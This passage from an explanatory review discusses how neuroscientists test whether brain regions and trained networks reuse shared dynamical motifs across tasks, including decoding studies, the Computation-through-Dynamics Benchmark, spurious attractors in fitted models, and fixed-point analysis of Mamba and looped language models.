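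They trained a classifier to decode the colour category from prefrontal activity in C2 and then applied it to C1. It performed above chance from 65 milliseconds after the object appeared, and a classifier trained on C1 did so in C2 from 84 milliseconds. The two tasks require different eye movements, so the classifier can't have been decoding the planned movement. Another classifier, trained to decode the response in S1, also worked in C1, from 128 milliseconds.

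The prefrontal cortex was the main region where tasks shared a representation of colour. This shared representation was weaker and appeared later in three other regions, and it was absent in the striatum, even though colour could be decoded there within a single task. In all five regions, tasks shared a representation of the response.

The order of events also fits a task built from parts. In C1, the shared colour signal appeared 63 milliseconds before the shared response signal. On individual trials, the strength of the colour signal predicted the later response signal along axis 1 but not axis 2, whereas in C2 it predicted the response along axis 2. When C1 followed S1 (with a block of C2 in between), accuracy in reading the shared colour signal rose from 64% to 69% between trials 40 and 110, as the monkeys discovered which task they were doing.

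Two tasks can share a subspace without sharing a motif. Suppose that in both tasks a positive x stands for red and a negative x for green, but x(t+1) = x(t) in the first and x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) in the second. Without noise, a classifier that reads the sign of x works perfectly in both, even though the network stores the colour in the first task and is losing it in the second as x shrinks towards zero. Conversely, two ring attractors in orthogonal subspaces can have the same dynamics, but a classifier trained on one would fail on the other.

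Tafazoli and colleagues show that the prefrontal cortex uses the same code for colour in two tasks and sends it to a different response in each. Driscoll and colleagues could also trace the fixed points in their trained networks. The evidence from the brain consists of decoding, projections and correlations, and two signals could also be correlated because one region drives both. Disturbing the colour signal in both tasks and comparing how the activity recovers would test for shared dynamics more directly. Tafazoli and colleagues also leave open whether shared subspaces help an animal learn a new task. In networks, this help with learning was the most persuasive evidence of reuse.

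*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) reports that the medial prefrontal cortex held memories in a shared subspace during a task with pairs of low and high tones. Greater overlap in this area was associated with better performance, but overlap in the parietal cortex was not. The shared subspace wasn't used when the task was passive, which links the sharing to what the animals were doing. However, this evidence also comes from classifiers.

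### When a model fits the recordings but not the dynamics

Nobody has the equations of a brain, so researchers often fit a model to recorded activity and search the model for fixed points. This assumes that a model has the right dynamics if it reproduces the activity, which isn't always true. Versteeg and colleagues therefore built the Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark, which provides simulated recordings from networks trained on tasks. Researchers can fit a model to these recordings and compare it with the network that generated them.

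It is easy to notice when a model is too limited to reproduce the recorded activity, but harder to notice when it has dynamics that the brain doesn't. For example, a fitted model may have an extra coordinate that has no effect on its predicted firing rates but has attractors of its own. A fixed-point search would find these attractors, and they could be mistaken for motifs in the brain. The benchmark paper cites earlier work in which models with such spurious features often reproduced activity better than models without them, so the best-fitting model can have the wrong dynamics.

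We can also infer the wrong inputs when we fit a model. The one-unit network from earlier, x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u), stays at 0.957 after a pulse because it has an attractor there. The model x(t+1) = v(t) has no memory, but it fits the same recording perfectly if we infer an input v that stays at 0.957. We can distinguish the two only by disturbing the state. If we push it to −0.2, the network moves to −0.957 and the bit flips, whereas the model returns to 0.957 one step later.

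Versteeg and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems by fitting 30 models to a simulated three-bit memory network. They gave the models the true inputs and varied their size from 3 to 64 dimensions, with five random starts at each size. The 3-dimensional models reproduced the firing rates poorly. As the number of dimensions grew, the models contained more activity that the original network's activity could not explain.

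Two checks don't require knowing the true system. One hides some neurons from the model and tests how well it predicts their activity. The other tests whether the model's internal state can be recovered from its own predicted firing rates, which is impossible for an invented coordinate that doesn't affect those rates. Across the 30 models, both checks agreed closely with measures based on the true network. No similar check exists for inputs in most recordings, including the rat recordings analyzed with InputDSA, because the true inputs are unknown.

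### Beyond small networks

The networks in these comparisons mostly have a few hundred units or fewer, and nearly all perform tasks from the neuroscience laboratory. Hannagan's analysis of an image classifier with 4,096 neurons suggests that fixed-point searches can work on larger models, but it doesn't show that other classifiers have the same fixed points. Guilhot and colleagues' Mamba models were small and learned one compound task. We can't tell from this evidence whether large language models that carry a state arrive at common motifs.

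The design of such models may rule out some motifs. In a Mamba layer, the state follows a linear rule when the input is constant. A linear rule can have one fixed point, a continuum of them or none, but never exactly two. A single layer therefore can't store a bit in two point attractors the way the one-unit network does. It would have to use a continuum of fixed points or a slowly fading state. A looped language model, which applies the same layers to its own output several times, doesn't have this restriction. If it receives the same input on every pass, researchers could search it for fixed points in the usual way and compare the results across training runs.
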